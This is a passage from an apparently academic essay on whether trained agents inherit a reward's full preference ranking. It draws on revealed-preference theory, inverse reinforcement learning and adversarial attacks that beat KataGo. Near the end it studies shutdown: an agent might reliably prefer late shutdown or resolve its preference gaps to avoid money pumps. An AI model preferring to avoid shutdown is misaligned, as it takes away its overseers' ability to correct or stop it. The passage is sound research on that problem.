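Six failures are a small number, but they show that agents can play perfectly in their own games and still make mistakes in positions those games don't reach. Without the solver's help, agents chose a best move on 78.5% of turns in their own Connect Four games and in 33 of 56 randomly generated positions (59%). That comparison is harder to interpret because these agents also made mistakes in every one of their own games, and the random positions may have been more difficult.

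No solver can handle full-size Go, so researchers have looked for failures by training opponents to cause them. Their usual target is KataGo, an open-source program that also learned mainly from games against itself. In ordinary play it is far stronger than any human. South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, played it in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game heavily and won the second by four and a half points, as the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

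In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. KataGo's search is measured in visits per move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

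The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

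KataGo probably meets few such positions in self-play, since neither side is trying to set the trap. The effect of extra practice supports this explanation. After its developers had 0.08% of its training games start from such positions, a later version won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

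These losses also show that KataGo does not play optimally from the starting position. An optimal Go strategy, like a weak solution of checkers, would need an answer to whatever the opponent plays, including an attempt to set this trap. KataGo is therefore a less exact example of the hallway problem than the Chomp agents, but it does show how large a policy's errors can be in positions that its own play rarely produces.

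In the main follow-up, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, each against newly trained adversaries and with 65,536 visits per move:

- KataGo's developers had kept adding hand-made examples of the trap to its training. A new adversary won 56% of games against the version from May 2024.
- Tseng and colleagues put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against an adversary that was itself learning. The last adversary won 42% of games.
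- They also built a Go program on a different network design, a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. It lost 78% of games.

Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so they suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only ever faces an opponent with the same blind spots. The weakness may well have persisted after their study. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing in a messy, foolish-looking way, though this was a remark rather than a test result.

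The nine-round experiment bears on Thorstad's claim that agents carry over what they have learned to similar situations. After training, the program beat the earlier adversaries in nearly all games when it had enough search. It then lost to new versions of the trap that differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and the new versions no harder to defend against. The program's defense therefore failed to carry over to similar positions. But the adversaries were searching for such failures, so we can't infer from their win rates how often a program would fail in a new position that was not chosen to defeat it.

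KataGo estimates its chance of winning from any position it meets, so it can rank moves in these positions too. The simplest explanation of its losses is that the estimates are badly wrong, so it would also be a mistake to infer that it prefers losing. An agent in the hallway example that took C in the second room might prefer more coins but have miscounted. An observer could not tell from that choice alone whether the agent ranked outcomes differently from the reward or was mistaken about which outcome it would get.

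## How varied choices bring out the lower ranks

The argument so far has mostly held the option set fixed, but few agents face the same choice over and over. A corridor that is open in one episode may be closed in the next, and an option the agent passes up in one place may be the best available in another. This is a serious objection to the argument, because with enough variety in the options, top choices alone can reveal the whole ranking.

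Suppose an operator at the junction keeps closing the corridor that the agent has just taken. With all four open, the agent goes to A, which settles three pairs. With A closed it goes to B, which settles B against C and B against D. With only C and D left it goes to C. Three nested option sets have settled all six pairs. In general, *n* − 1 nested sets settle

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

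pairs, which is all of them.

Fewer sets would not be enough. If B and C are neighbors in a strict ranking, no option lies between them, so comparisons with other options cannot establish their order. The agent has to choose from a set that contains both of them and nothing it ranks higher. Otherwise, we could swap B and C in the ranking without changing any of its choices. Each set has only one top option, so every option except the last needs its own set, in which it ranks first and its lower neighbor is also present.

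The arrangement of the sets matters as well as their number. In one maze, the left door leads to a choice between A and D, and the right door to a choice between B and C. A policy that is optimal in every state chooses A over D, B over C, and the left door over the right, which amounts to choosing A over B. These are also three choices, but as in a knockout tournament, they identify the best outcome without identifying the second best, because D could rank anywhere below A.

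The nested sets also have a weakness. They produce a ranking even for an agent that chooses inconsistently, because each option is removed once the agent takes it and is never compared again. If an agent makes the three choices above but goes to D when only B and D are open, the operator would still write down A, B, C, D and wrongly predict that the agent will choose B over D. The method reveals a ranking only if the agent chooses consistently across option sets. Economists have worked out exactly what that requires.

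### When choices amount to a ranking

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a condition on shoppers' choices, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when a second is affordable, the shopper doesn't buy the second at other prices when the first is affordable. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, gives the original wording and several modern versions. In the usual version for option sets in general, if an agent chooses X from a set that also contains Y, it never chooses Y and rejects X from any other set containing both.

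Kenneth Arrow extended the analysis in 1959 from shopping baskets to choices from any finite set. Let C(S) be the options that an agent is willing to take from the set S. There may be several, if it sometimes takes one and sometimes another. He (2012), in *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem*, states Arrow's condition for a set S inside a larger set T. If S contains at least one option from C(T), then

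$$C(S)=C(T)\cap S$$

If the operator closes some corridors but leaves at least one of the agent's favorites open, the agent's favorites among the remaining corridors are exactly its old favorites that are still open.

Amartya Sen's version has two parts. Condition α requires that if the agent would take an option from a set, it would also take that option from any subset containing it. Condition β applies when the agent would take either of two options from the subset. If it would also take one of them from the larger set, it must be willing to take the other from that set too.

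The theorem that grew out of this work, as Border presents it, assumes that the agent always takes something and that the option sets include every pair and every triple. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking exists such that the agent takes exactly the top-ranked options from each set. The weak axiom is also equivalent to α and β together under these assumptions. Four corridors have six pairs and four triples, so the theorem requires ten option sets, while the nested method used three.

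He explains that the pairs make the ranking complete and the triples rule out cycles. Suppose an agent takes a single option from each set, and it takes B over C and C over D. When offered all three, it can't take C, because α would then require C over B. It can't take D either, because α would require D over C. So it takes B, and α then requires B over D.

An agent that never has two favorites in one set satisfies β automatically. β matters for an agent with a preferential gap. Thornley's ice-cream eater takes either flavor when offered pistachio and mint. With mint choc chip also on the menu, he might still take pistachio but would never take plain mint. His choices satisfy α and violate β, so no complete ranking fits them. To detect this, an observer would have to see several choices from the same menu, and it can be hard to tell how many choices someone has made. Border imagines a diner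 who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. This could be three choices from one menu or a single choice of a plan for the week.

If some option sets are missing, an inconsistency can go unnoticed. Border gives the example of an agent that faces only the three pairs among three options and chooses in a circle, such as B over C, C over D and D over B. No two of these choices contradict each other, so the weak axiom holds, but no transitive ranking fits. Marcel Richter's stronger condition works for any family of sets. Suppose a chain of choices leads from X to Y, with the agent taking each option when the next was available. Richter's condition requires that if the agent would take Y from a set containing X, it would also take X from that set. An agent that always takes something satisfies this condition if and only if some complete, transitive ranking fits its choices.

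The theorems can establish that some ranking fits the choices, but several rankings may fit. For example, a single trip to A with all four corridors open trivially satisfies Richter's condition, yet it is consistent with six strict rankings. The condition about neighbors determines whether only one ranking fits.

A developer who builds the training environment can more easily offer an agent every pair and triple of options than a researcher who tests real shoppers can. Border notes that theorems requiring all these menus are useless to such researchers, because shoppers never face them. He also shows that pairs and triples aren't essential. It is enough to offer a collection of sets from which the agent chooses each option at least once, along with every union of two or three of those sets. If the agent takes B from one set and C from another, offering the two sets together compares B with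 C, whatever else they contain.

### Gambles that compare lower options

Chance can bring out the lower ranks while A remains within reach. Suppose the agent can open one of two doors. The first leads to A or B with equal probability, and the second leads to A or C. The best outcome is the same for both, but the first door is worth 8 points on average and the second 6.5. If each door leads to A with probability *p*, the difference is

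$$[10p+6(1-p)]-[10p+3(1-p)]=3(1-p)$$

A cancels out, leaving a comparison between B and C. An optimal policy must take the first door for any *p* below 1, although the incentive shrinks as A becomes more likely. At *p* = 0.99, the incentive is only 0.03 points.

The same reasoning applies beyond the door example. In a Markov decision process, every action is a lottery over next states, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the lotteries that a set of optimal policies selects as preferred to those it does not select.

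Comparing sure options with the same gamble can reveal how an agent ranks them. Suppose the agent chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.45 and D otherwise. The gamble is worth 4.5, so the agent chooses B. When offered C for certain or the same gamble, it takes the gamble. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers B to C, even though it never chose between them directly and could have reached A in both choices.

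Varying the probability also shows how far apart the options are. With an even chance of A, the agent keeps B. It takes the gamble at 0.75 and at 0.625, but keeps B at 0.5625. These four choices place B between 5.625 and 6.25 on a scale where D is 0 and A is 10, and each further choice can halve the interval. Choices among guaranteed outcomes could not do this, however many the agent made, because they reveal only the order of the options.

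To infer a preference for B over C from the choice between the two doors, we also have to assume that the shared chance of A makes no difference. This consistency condition is the independence axiom, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. The reward satisfies it because it ranks gambles by expected return. But if training never included a choice between only B and C, a policy could take the first door and still go to C when only B and C are open.

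### Changing the environment or the reward

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) turns pairwise tests and gambles into a method for recovering a reward that depends only on the state. The experimenter decides where each action leads, observes the agent's optimal policy, and then sets up another environment with the same states.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays in the first state and also moves there from the second, the first is worth at least as much as the second. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so it halves the number of candidates for the best state. With eight states, finding the best takes three experiments. The same procedure finds the worst state.

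In the second stage, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, where it would then remain. The experimenter adjusts the odds for every state in parallel, halving the interval each time, as with B above. The number of experiments needed to estimate the rewards of *d* states to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows only as log(*d*/ε).

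This recovers the reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, neither of which changes behavior in any environment. The constant has no effect because the agent in this model never stops acting, so every policy collects it equally often. Amin and Singh regard these differences as a matter of units and distinguish them from the ambiguity that remains when an experiment is too narrow. The ambiguity between B and C at the junction is of this second kind, which further experiments can remove. The exception is a constant reward, which no series of experiments can rule out because every policy is optimal for it.

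Nobody can rearrange a real environment so freely, and Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried was off by more than 5 points on its worst square. In another example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, so an observer can't tell whether another square, *y*, is worth anything to it. When new walls put *x* at least eleven steps away and *y* within four, the agent goes to *y*.

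*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) keeps the layout the same and varies the reward. A person has a fixed private reward for each state, and every task adds a known reward to it. Suppose we close room A and add coins to room C until the agent switches from B to C. It switches when the extra coins exceed 3, so the gap between B and C is 3. If its private rewards were twice as large, it would switch at 6. The extra coins provide a unit of measurement that fixes the scale factor, leaving only the constant ambiguous.

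Their method gives one reference state a reward of zero and lets the agent either stay in any other state or move to the reference state. The agent's choice shows whether the private reward plus the added reward is above or below zero. The experimenter can again search all the states at once, so the number of demonstrations depends on the accuracy, not the number of states.

Their proof that only a constant remains undetermined uses two private rewards that differ by more than a constant, and adds a task reward that exactly cancels one of them. An agent with the canceled private reward now gets zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. An agent with the other private reward still gets different total rewards in at least two states, and if it can choose between them, it must choose the one with the higher total.

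In a fixed environment, this works only if the agent has enough control over which states it reaches. If every action led to the same place, the agent's choices would reveal nothing, whatever rewards the experimenter added. Amin and colleagues show that any pattern of differences between state rewards stays hidden unless at least two policies earn different totals from it.

Agents that act with some randomness reveal more about the reward than agents that always take a best action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* considers agents that earn a bonus for randomness and therefore take every action sometimes, with probabilities that reflect how good each one is. It proves that their behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions as well as states. If the reward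 depends only on the state, one environment can be enough. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), one is enough exactly when shaping with any non-constant potential would make the reward depend on the action.

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse problem, in which an observer knows which actions are optimal for every reward of a given type and tries to infer where actions lead. For rewards that depend on the state and action, this information also determines how much better any action is than any other when the same policy follows both. Optimal choices over a wide enough range of tasks therefore show how much better one inferior action is than another. Batra finds that rewards that depend only on states reveal less about where actions lead, because they can favor an action only through the states it leads to.

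### Actions that are never best

The same distinction limits what new environments can reveal about a reward. If the reward depends only on states, an experimenter can restrict the agent's choice to any two states. But if an action carries its own penalty, the agent incurs it wherever the action leads, and the penalty may be so large that no destination makes up for it.

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies under all dynamics and still rank some policies differently, even when the best policy depends on the dynamics. For example, suppose the discount factor is one half and there are two rooms. In the first room, levers *a* and *b* are free, *c* costs 30 coins and *d* costs 40. The second room has a single lever, which pays 10 coins. The experimenter chooses where each lever leads. The second reward is the same as the first, except that the costs of *c* and *d* are swapped.

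An agent that pulls only the zero-reward levers and the lever that gives 10 never earns less than zero. The most an agent could earn from any starting point is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20. Under the original reward, pulling *c* therefore earns at most −30 + ½ × 20 = −20, and pulling *d* at most −30. After the swap, the limits are −30 for *c* and −20 for *d*. So no optimal policy pulls either lever, under either reward and whatever the dynamics. Since the two rewards are otherwise identical, they always have the same optimal policies.

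The best policy depends on the dynamics. If *a* leads to the second room and *b* leads back to the first, *a* is better, and if they trade destinations, *b* is better. But the two rewards rank policies differently. Suppose all four levers lead back to the first room. Under the original reward, always pulling *c* earns −60 and always pulling *d* earns −80. After the swap, these totals are reversed. Randomizing the destinations doesn't help, because the reward for pulling each lever stays the same.

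The same problem came up with another conjecture when Frank_R, in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, asked whether one could slightly change a utility function, far from what the optimal policy does, and leave that policy optimal. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because utility could drop to zero after an action the optimal policy never takes. One fix she suggested was to make utility independent of actions, which would also exclude levers with prices.

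An experimenter with more control could still compare *c* and *d*, most simply by disabling *a* and *b*. Another way is to add a large enough known reward. For example, the experimenter could put 100 extra coins in the second room, let its lever keep the agent there, and have *c* and *d* lead to it while *a* and *b* lead back to the first room. The second room is then worth 220, so pulling *c* earns −30 + 110 = 80 and pulling *d* earns 70. Pulling a free lever first only delays this and earns 40 at best. The agent therefore pulls *c*, or *d* if the prices are swapped.

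*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if adding a reward preserves the optimal policies for every base reward, it also preserves the whole policy ordering. This explains why added rewards are so informative. Swapping the prices adds −10 to *c* and +10 to *d*. That leaves the optimal policies unchanged with the original prices, but if all four levers in the first room were free, it could make *d* the best of them.

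### What training has to include

If B and C are the only options in a training episode, an optimal policy must go to B. A policy that was optimal in training on every pair of trajectories would have preferences that match the reward's ordering of them, at least in the situations where it met them. The inheritance claim would then hold for those trajectories without any assumption about generalization. Ten corridors make only 45 pairs, but twenty steps with two actions each make more than a million trajectories and about 550 billion pairs.

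Far fewer comparisons are enough if the policy also chooses consistently across option sets, though training doesn't guarantee this. To reveal the order of B and C, training must include a set where they are the two best options, or gambles whose values depend on which of them is better, such as the two doors. A chain of such comparisons can order two options that are further apart, so nine well-chosen sets could determine the order of all ten corridors. To reveal the order of two levers that are never best, training has to remove the better levers or change the rewards.

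Repeating the same choices doesn't help because, as Amin and colleagues point out, a learner can then copy the first demonstration without knowing the reward. Even when the choices vary at random, the learner gets much less practice with the lower ranks than with the higher ones. Suppose each corridor at the junction is closed in 10% of episodes, independently of the others. The order of B and C matters only when A is closed and B and C are both open, which happens in 8.1% of episodes. The order of C and D matters in 0.81%. A policy that swapped C and D but was otherwise optimal would still earn 99.7% of the maximum. With ten corridors, the order of the last two would matter in about one episode in 120 million.

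## A preference that is not revealed may still exist

If the order of B and C never mattered in training, it is tempting to conclude that the agent has no preference between them. But we could mean four different things when we say that the order is open:

- Observers can't tell whether the agent prefers B or C.
- The optimality of its policy doesn't determine which it prefers.
- The agent has no preference between B and C.
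- The agent has a preferential gap between B and C.

None of the first three entails the next. Suppose training often closed A and the policy is optimal in every state, so it must take B over C when A is closed. Optimality then determines the agent's preference between B and C, but an observer who has only watched episodes with A open and doesn't know how many coins the rooms hold can't tell which one the agent prefers.

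Now suppose A was open in every episode. The program that stores the expected return of each corridor would still take B over C every time if A were closed. This preference comes from how the program chooses, not from its being optimal.

Another agent stores a value of 5 for both B and C, raises a room's value whenever somebody adds to it, and breaks ties at random. Any addition to one room, however small, makes the agent prefer that room, so its lack of preference between B and C is indifference rather than a gap.

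The theorems about optimal policies support only the claim about optimality. We need evidence about a particular agent to conclude that it lacks a preference or has a gap in its preferences.

### What the agent would choose

An agent has a behavioral preference for B over C if it would choose B when offered both. It can therefore have this preference without ever facing the choice, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

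For a neural network, unlike the program whose only instruction is to take corridor A, the conditional usually has a definite answer. The network turns any input of the right format into a probability for each action. Training adjusts its weights using only some inputs, but the same weights produce an output for all the others. If an engineer feeds the network an image of the junction with A and D closed, it returns probabilities for going to B and C. Its weights already determined those probabilities before the test.

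The answer can depend on how the engineer presents the choice. The engineer might block A and D with doors, block them with rubble, or leave both corridors out of the image. A network that was trained on none of these cases could go to B in one and C in another. We would then have to say either that it has no general preference between B and C, or that it has one preference between them when doors block A and D and a separate one when rubble does.

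The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to defining preference by choice. In his view, a preference is a mental ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant, and it leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. An agent that prefers B may go to C because it mistakes an open door for a closed one. People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as an opponent's next move, and game theory relies on these preferences when it assigns values to outcomes that only the other player can bring about. Hausman thinks hypothetical choices don't avoid the problem, because what people would choose depends on what they would believe their options to be. He regards a disposition to choose, given certain beliefs, as already a mental preference.

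Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that we have to mention an agent's beliefs when we describe the options it is choosing between, but argues that preference can still be a matter of behavior. On this approach, an agent that thinks B is closed isn't choosing between B and C, so its trip to C doesn't count against a preference for B.

The disagreement matters less for artificial agents than for people, since Hausman accepts that we can attribute preferences to robots as dispositions that depend on beliefs. But the definition of preference affects how hard completeness is to satisfy. A network that always takes its most probable action has complete behavioral preferences almost automatically. Hausman doubts that any person has complete preferences in his sense, because ranking so many alternatives by everything relevant would take an extraordinary feat of evaluation.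 In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma notes that Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealizations. If the inheritance claim is about preferences in Hausman's sense, it needs more evidence than a record of reliable choices. On either view, an agent can prefer B to C without ever having shown it.

### The improvement test

An agent that likes two options equally might still always select the same one, which can also make it look as if it has a preference. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, separates behavioral preference (what an agent would select) from cognitive preference (which options it likes at least as much as others).

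Danan's example is a shopper who always takes the basket with the larger total quantity of two goods and, if the totals are equal, the basket with more of the first good. The shopper might really want more of the first good, or might care only about the total and use the first good to break ties. In 1954, Leonard Savage suggested a test: add a small bonus to the basket rejected in a tie. Any bonus reverses the choice if the shopper cares only about the total, but a small enough bonus doesn't if the shopper really prefers more of the first good. Danan proves that choices determine tastes uniquely if the tastes are complete and continuous, a slight change can always improve an option, and the agent always selects what it strictly prefers. Under these conditions, the shopper cares only about the total.

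The same could be true of a network that gives B a probability of 50.1% and C 49.9%. If the operator always takes the most probable action, the agent goes to B every time, so by Thornley's definition it prefers B. A tiny addition to C might reverse the choice. However, Danan's conditions are harder to rely on here, because a small change to a network's input may leave its output unchanged or change it erratically.

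Danan assumes complete tastes in this proof, and had noted in *Dissertation Abstract* (2005) that revealing preferences gets more complicated without that assumption. An agent with a gap between B and C still has to go to one of them. If it sometimes goes to B and sometimes to C, an experimenter can test for a gap by improving one of them, but needs three comparisons to interpret the result: B with C, C with an improved B that has a seventh coin, and the improved B with a copy of the original. The third comparison shows whether the agent considers the seventh coin an improvement.

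| B or C | Improved B or C | Improved B or original B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| sometimes each | always improved B | always improved B | This coin reveals no gap, though a smaller improvement might |
| sometimes each | sometimes each | always improved B | The agent has a gap between B and C |
| sometimes each | sometimes each | sometimes each | The coin does not count as an improvement, so the test is inconclusive |

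A test on an untrained pair may well be inconclusive. An agent that never had to count coins in B and C may choose between them at random because it doesn't notice how many there are. It would be a mistake to describe this as a gap in its preferences that persists when one option is improved. The experimenter also has to put the agent in three unfamiliar situations, and it might behave differently in each for reasons unrelated to coins.

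Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, developed a general theory of how choices can distinguish indifference from indecision. They showed that many economists' belief that revealed preferences must be complete depends on the weak axiom of revealed preference, and that a weaker axiom leaves room for indecision.

The ice-cream eater's choices violate the usual axiom but satisfy the weaker one. When the menu has pistachio, mint and mint choc chip, the weaker axiom requires him to be willing to take mint only if it is not inferior to any flavour he would take from that menu. Mint is not inferior to pistachio, but it is inferior to mint choc chip, so he may reject it.

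Eliaz and Ok's method treats an agent as indifferent between two options only if both compare the same way with every other option. Mint and pistachio don't meet this condition, because the agent reliably chooses mint choc chip over mint but not over pistachio. Mint choc chip is an improved version of mint, but other kinds of third option can also expose a gap.

The method can tell indifference from a gap only if the set includes an option that reveals the difference. If B and C were the only two options and the agent chose between them at random, it would count as indifferent, even if adding a seventh coin to B would have revealed a gap. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) also shows that the condition behind this method, called regularity, does not further restrict which patterns of choice the theory can explain. So when no available comparison distinguishes two options,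 the label "indifferent" seems to be partly a convention. The agent's choices can, however, positively show that it has a gap.

### Policies that are always slightly random

In the improvement test, we assume that we can tell "always" from "sometimes". Many trained policies give every action some probability, and an experimenter who only counts choices may miss the rare ones. An agent that goes to C 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never going there in a hundred trials. Reading the probabilities directly from the network avoids this problem, but we still have to decide how high a probability counts as reliable.

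Suppose an agent gives each room a score of one point per coin and chooses between scores *u* and *v* with the probability

$$P(u\text{ over }v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-v)}}$$

It then takes B's 6 coins over C's 3 with probability 95.3%, and A's 10 coins over nothing with probability 99.995%. If "reliably" means "with certainty", this agent has no preferences. Oddly, it also counts as having complete preferences on that reading. Its preferences would be incomplete only if it lacked a preference between two options and still lacked one after either was improved. Since it doesn't prefer any option to any other, no change is an improvement by its own standards.

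The same problem arises in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, where Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) work out when random choices could result from indifference. Choices pass their test if there is some complete ranking for which the agent gives a positive probability to exactly the top-ranked options in every set. A rule that gives every option a positive probability always passes, because the ranking can put all the options level. They add that if somebody chooses *x* over *y* 99% of the time, the person more plausibly prefers *x* and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the randomness to come from indifference alone.

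We could define preference by a threshold, but this can create gaps of its own. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another if it takes it at least 95% of the time. For the agent above, this requires a lead of ln 19, or about 2.94 coins. Offered rooms with 5 and 3 coins, the agent takes the 5 in 88% of cases, so by this definition it has no preference. If we raise the 3 coins to 6, it takes the 6 in 73% of cases, so it still has no preference. Yet it prefers 6 coins to 3. This is the same pattern as in the ice cream example, even though this agent puts every room on a single scale.

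Duncan Luce described preferences with this structure in 1956 to model people who can't perceive small differences. Such gaps are limited in size, and in our example the lack of preference can survive an improvement of at most twice 2.94 coins, or just under 6. Whether there is a gap also depends on decisions unrelated to the rooms. With a threshold of 85%, the agent prefers 5 coins to 3, and the gap between them disappears. If an operator makes the policy less random by multiplying all the scores by ten, a lead of one coin gives an option a probability of 99.995%.

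The size of the change in probability is more informative. As the smaller room goes from 3 coins to 6, the chance that this agent picks it over 5 coins rises from 12% to 73%, so the improvement affects its choices. If that chance barely changed, even though the agent nearly always took 6 coins over 3, we would have much better evidence of a gap.

Ok and Tserenjigmid give a similar example in which every available option has some chance of being chosen. An agent chooses evenly between *x* and *y* and between *x* and *z*, but chooses *y* more often than *z*, whether or not *x* is also available. These choices pass the test for indifference for the trivial reason above. They do not fit an agent that has a complete ranking and occasionally chooses a lower-ranked option, because such an agent would have to rank *x* equal to both *y* and *z* while ranking *y* above *z*.

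*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) attributes deliberate randomization in its experiments to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Someone who hedges prefers the mixture to either option alone. People's choices were often incompatible even with flexible models of complete preferences, so noise around a complete ranking doesn't always adequately explain them.

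An observer who assumes complete preferences can easily mistake a missing preference for noise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss people who compare pairs of answers from a language model and have to pick one each time. If two answers are incomparable to them, they may choose differently on another day, and a system that learns from their choices will treat these people as imperfectly rational. A reward model fitted to such data still scores both answers, so the reward can be complete even if the people's preferences were not.

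### Preferences that no choice could express

In the cases so far, an experimenter could always have offered the agent a choice between the two options. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome drew attention to preferences for which no such choice is possible. In this debate, a Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

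Mamou (2018) reconstructs Broome's argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains this apparent cycle by counting staying at home as two different options, because he thinks it is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering but not if the alternative is Rome. From best to worst, he ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

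The cycle has gone, but transitivity now implies that Maurice prefers staying at home, when the alternative is Rome, to going mountaineering. He can never choose between these two options, because if mountaineering is the alternative, staying at home means turning it down. Broome calls a preference "practical" if the person could actually choose between the two options. If people may always distinguish options in Maurice's way, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of practical preferences. Broome concludes that rationality must sometimes require indifference between finely distinguished options, which a Humean can't accept.

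James Dreier replied that Maurice's impractical preference has content, because we can ask him to imagine the comparison and tell us whether he cares about what he would be turning down. If he doesn't, his original choices were irrational. Mamou objects that this is the wrong test and gives the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing in her story suggests that she has the preference Dreier's test requires.

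The reward ordering ranks some pairs of trajectories that we can't practically offer the agent as a choice. Suppose every episode starts in the same place, and chance then determines whether the door to corridor A is open. The reward ranks going to B with the door closed, worth 6 points, above going to C with it open, worth 3. The agent can't choose between these trajectories because it doesn't control the door. An experimenter could install a lever that controls it, but pulling the lever would change the trajectories being compared. We could avoid the problem by treating all trajectories with the same number of coins as one option. But this would assume that the door doesn't affect the agent's preferences, just as it doesn't affect the reward, which is part of what we want to find out.

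Savage's theory relies throughout on comparisons that involve impossible acts. In his framework, which Benavoli and colleagues adopt, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If the corridor to room A can be open or closed and the possible outcomes are four rooms, there are 4² = 16 acts. Four of them lead to room A even when its corridor is closed, so nobody could perform them, but Savage's axioms require the agent to rank all 16. This requirement is useful because a full ranking that satisfies the axioms determines both how likely the agent thinks each state is and how much it values each outcome, up to the choice of scale.

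There is a good case for taking impractical preferences seriously in artificial agents. The program that stores expected returns has a 6 for going to B with A closed and a 3 for going to C with A open, and it uses both numbers in other choices. It would be strange to say that it doesn't rank the two just because no arrangement of doors offers them together. The best argument against taking such preferences seriously is that they are too easy to attribute. If we may describe options as finely as we like and fill in any preferences that can't be tested, even an agent that takes B over C, C over D and D over B has a complete and transitive ranking. We could then infer nothing about an agent's behavior from the fact that its preferences are complete.

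It seems reasonable to count a stored ranking as a preference if there is independent evidence that it guides choices the agent can make, but not to assume one just to complete the list. The three-trajectory theorem about shutdown doesn't depend on this question, because it requires preferences only among two late shutdowns and an early one, and an agent could face each of those choices.

### What this means for shutdown

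If the inheritance claim were true, every agent trained to optimality on a reward would have complete preferences and so satisfy the theorem's completeness assumption. Rejecting the claim removes this reason to expect completeness, but there are others. An operator may always take the agent's most probable action, or the agent may compute a value for every option and choose the highest. These are ordinary ways to build and run an agent, so completeness may still be common.

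Thornley's proposal requires much more than the absence of one argument for completeness. His agents must choose randomly between every pair of trajectories of different lengths, and keep doing so no matter how much better one of them becomes. His own example of a preferential gap, between pistachio and mint, isn't that robust, since raisins would be enough to create a preference.

If training never makes an agent choose between early and late shutdown, an optimal agent may still reliably choose late shutdown, which Thornley wants to avoid. An optimal agent may also be exactly indifferent between the two, but it would then prefer late shutdown as soon as that offered one more coin. An agent that lacks a preference only below some threshold might be neutral when staying on earns 5 extra coins but not when it earns 10. For this reason, Thornley and his colleagues train agents specifically to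 choose randomly between shutdown times.

A gap also has to last. Suppose an agent prefers B to C but has a gap between D and each of them. It has a ticket for B, swaps it for D, and then swaps D for C. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up with C when it could have kept B. Philosophers call this a money pump, and one worry is that a capable agent would notice the danger and fill in its missing preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by sticking to a plan not to trade D for C once it has given up B. This would let the agent keep its gaps, but training that leaves its preferences incomplete won't necessarily also give it the disposition to stick to plans.

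## What training leaves among the options it discards

During training, an agent usually tries options that its final policy avoids. The inheritance claim doesn't follow from optimality, but it could still be true of trained agents if the learning algorithm retains enough information about inferior options. Algorithms differ greatly in how much of this information they retain.

### Q-learning stores a value for every action

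Q-learning, which dates from 1989, estimates the return that each action would bring if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. Its simplest version keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. When the agent takes the action, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, the algorithm moves the entry toward a new estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

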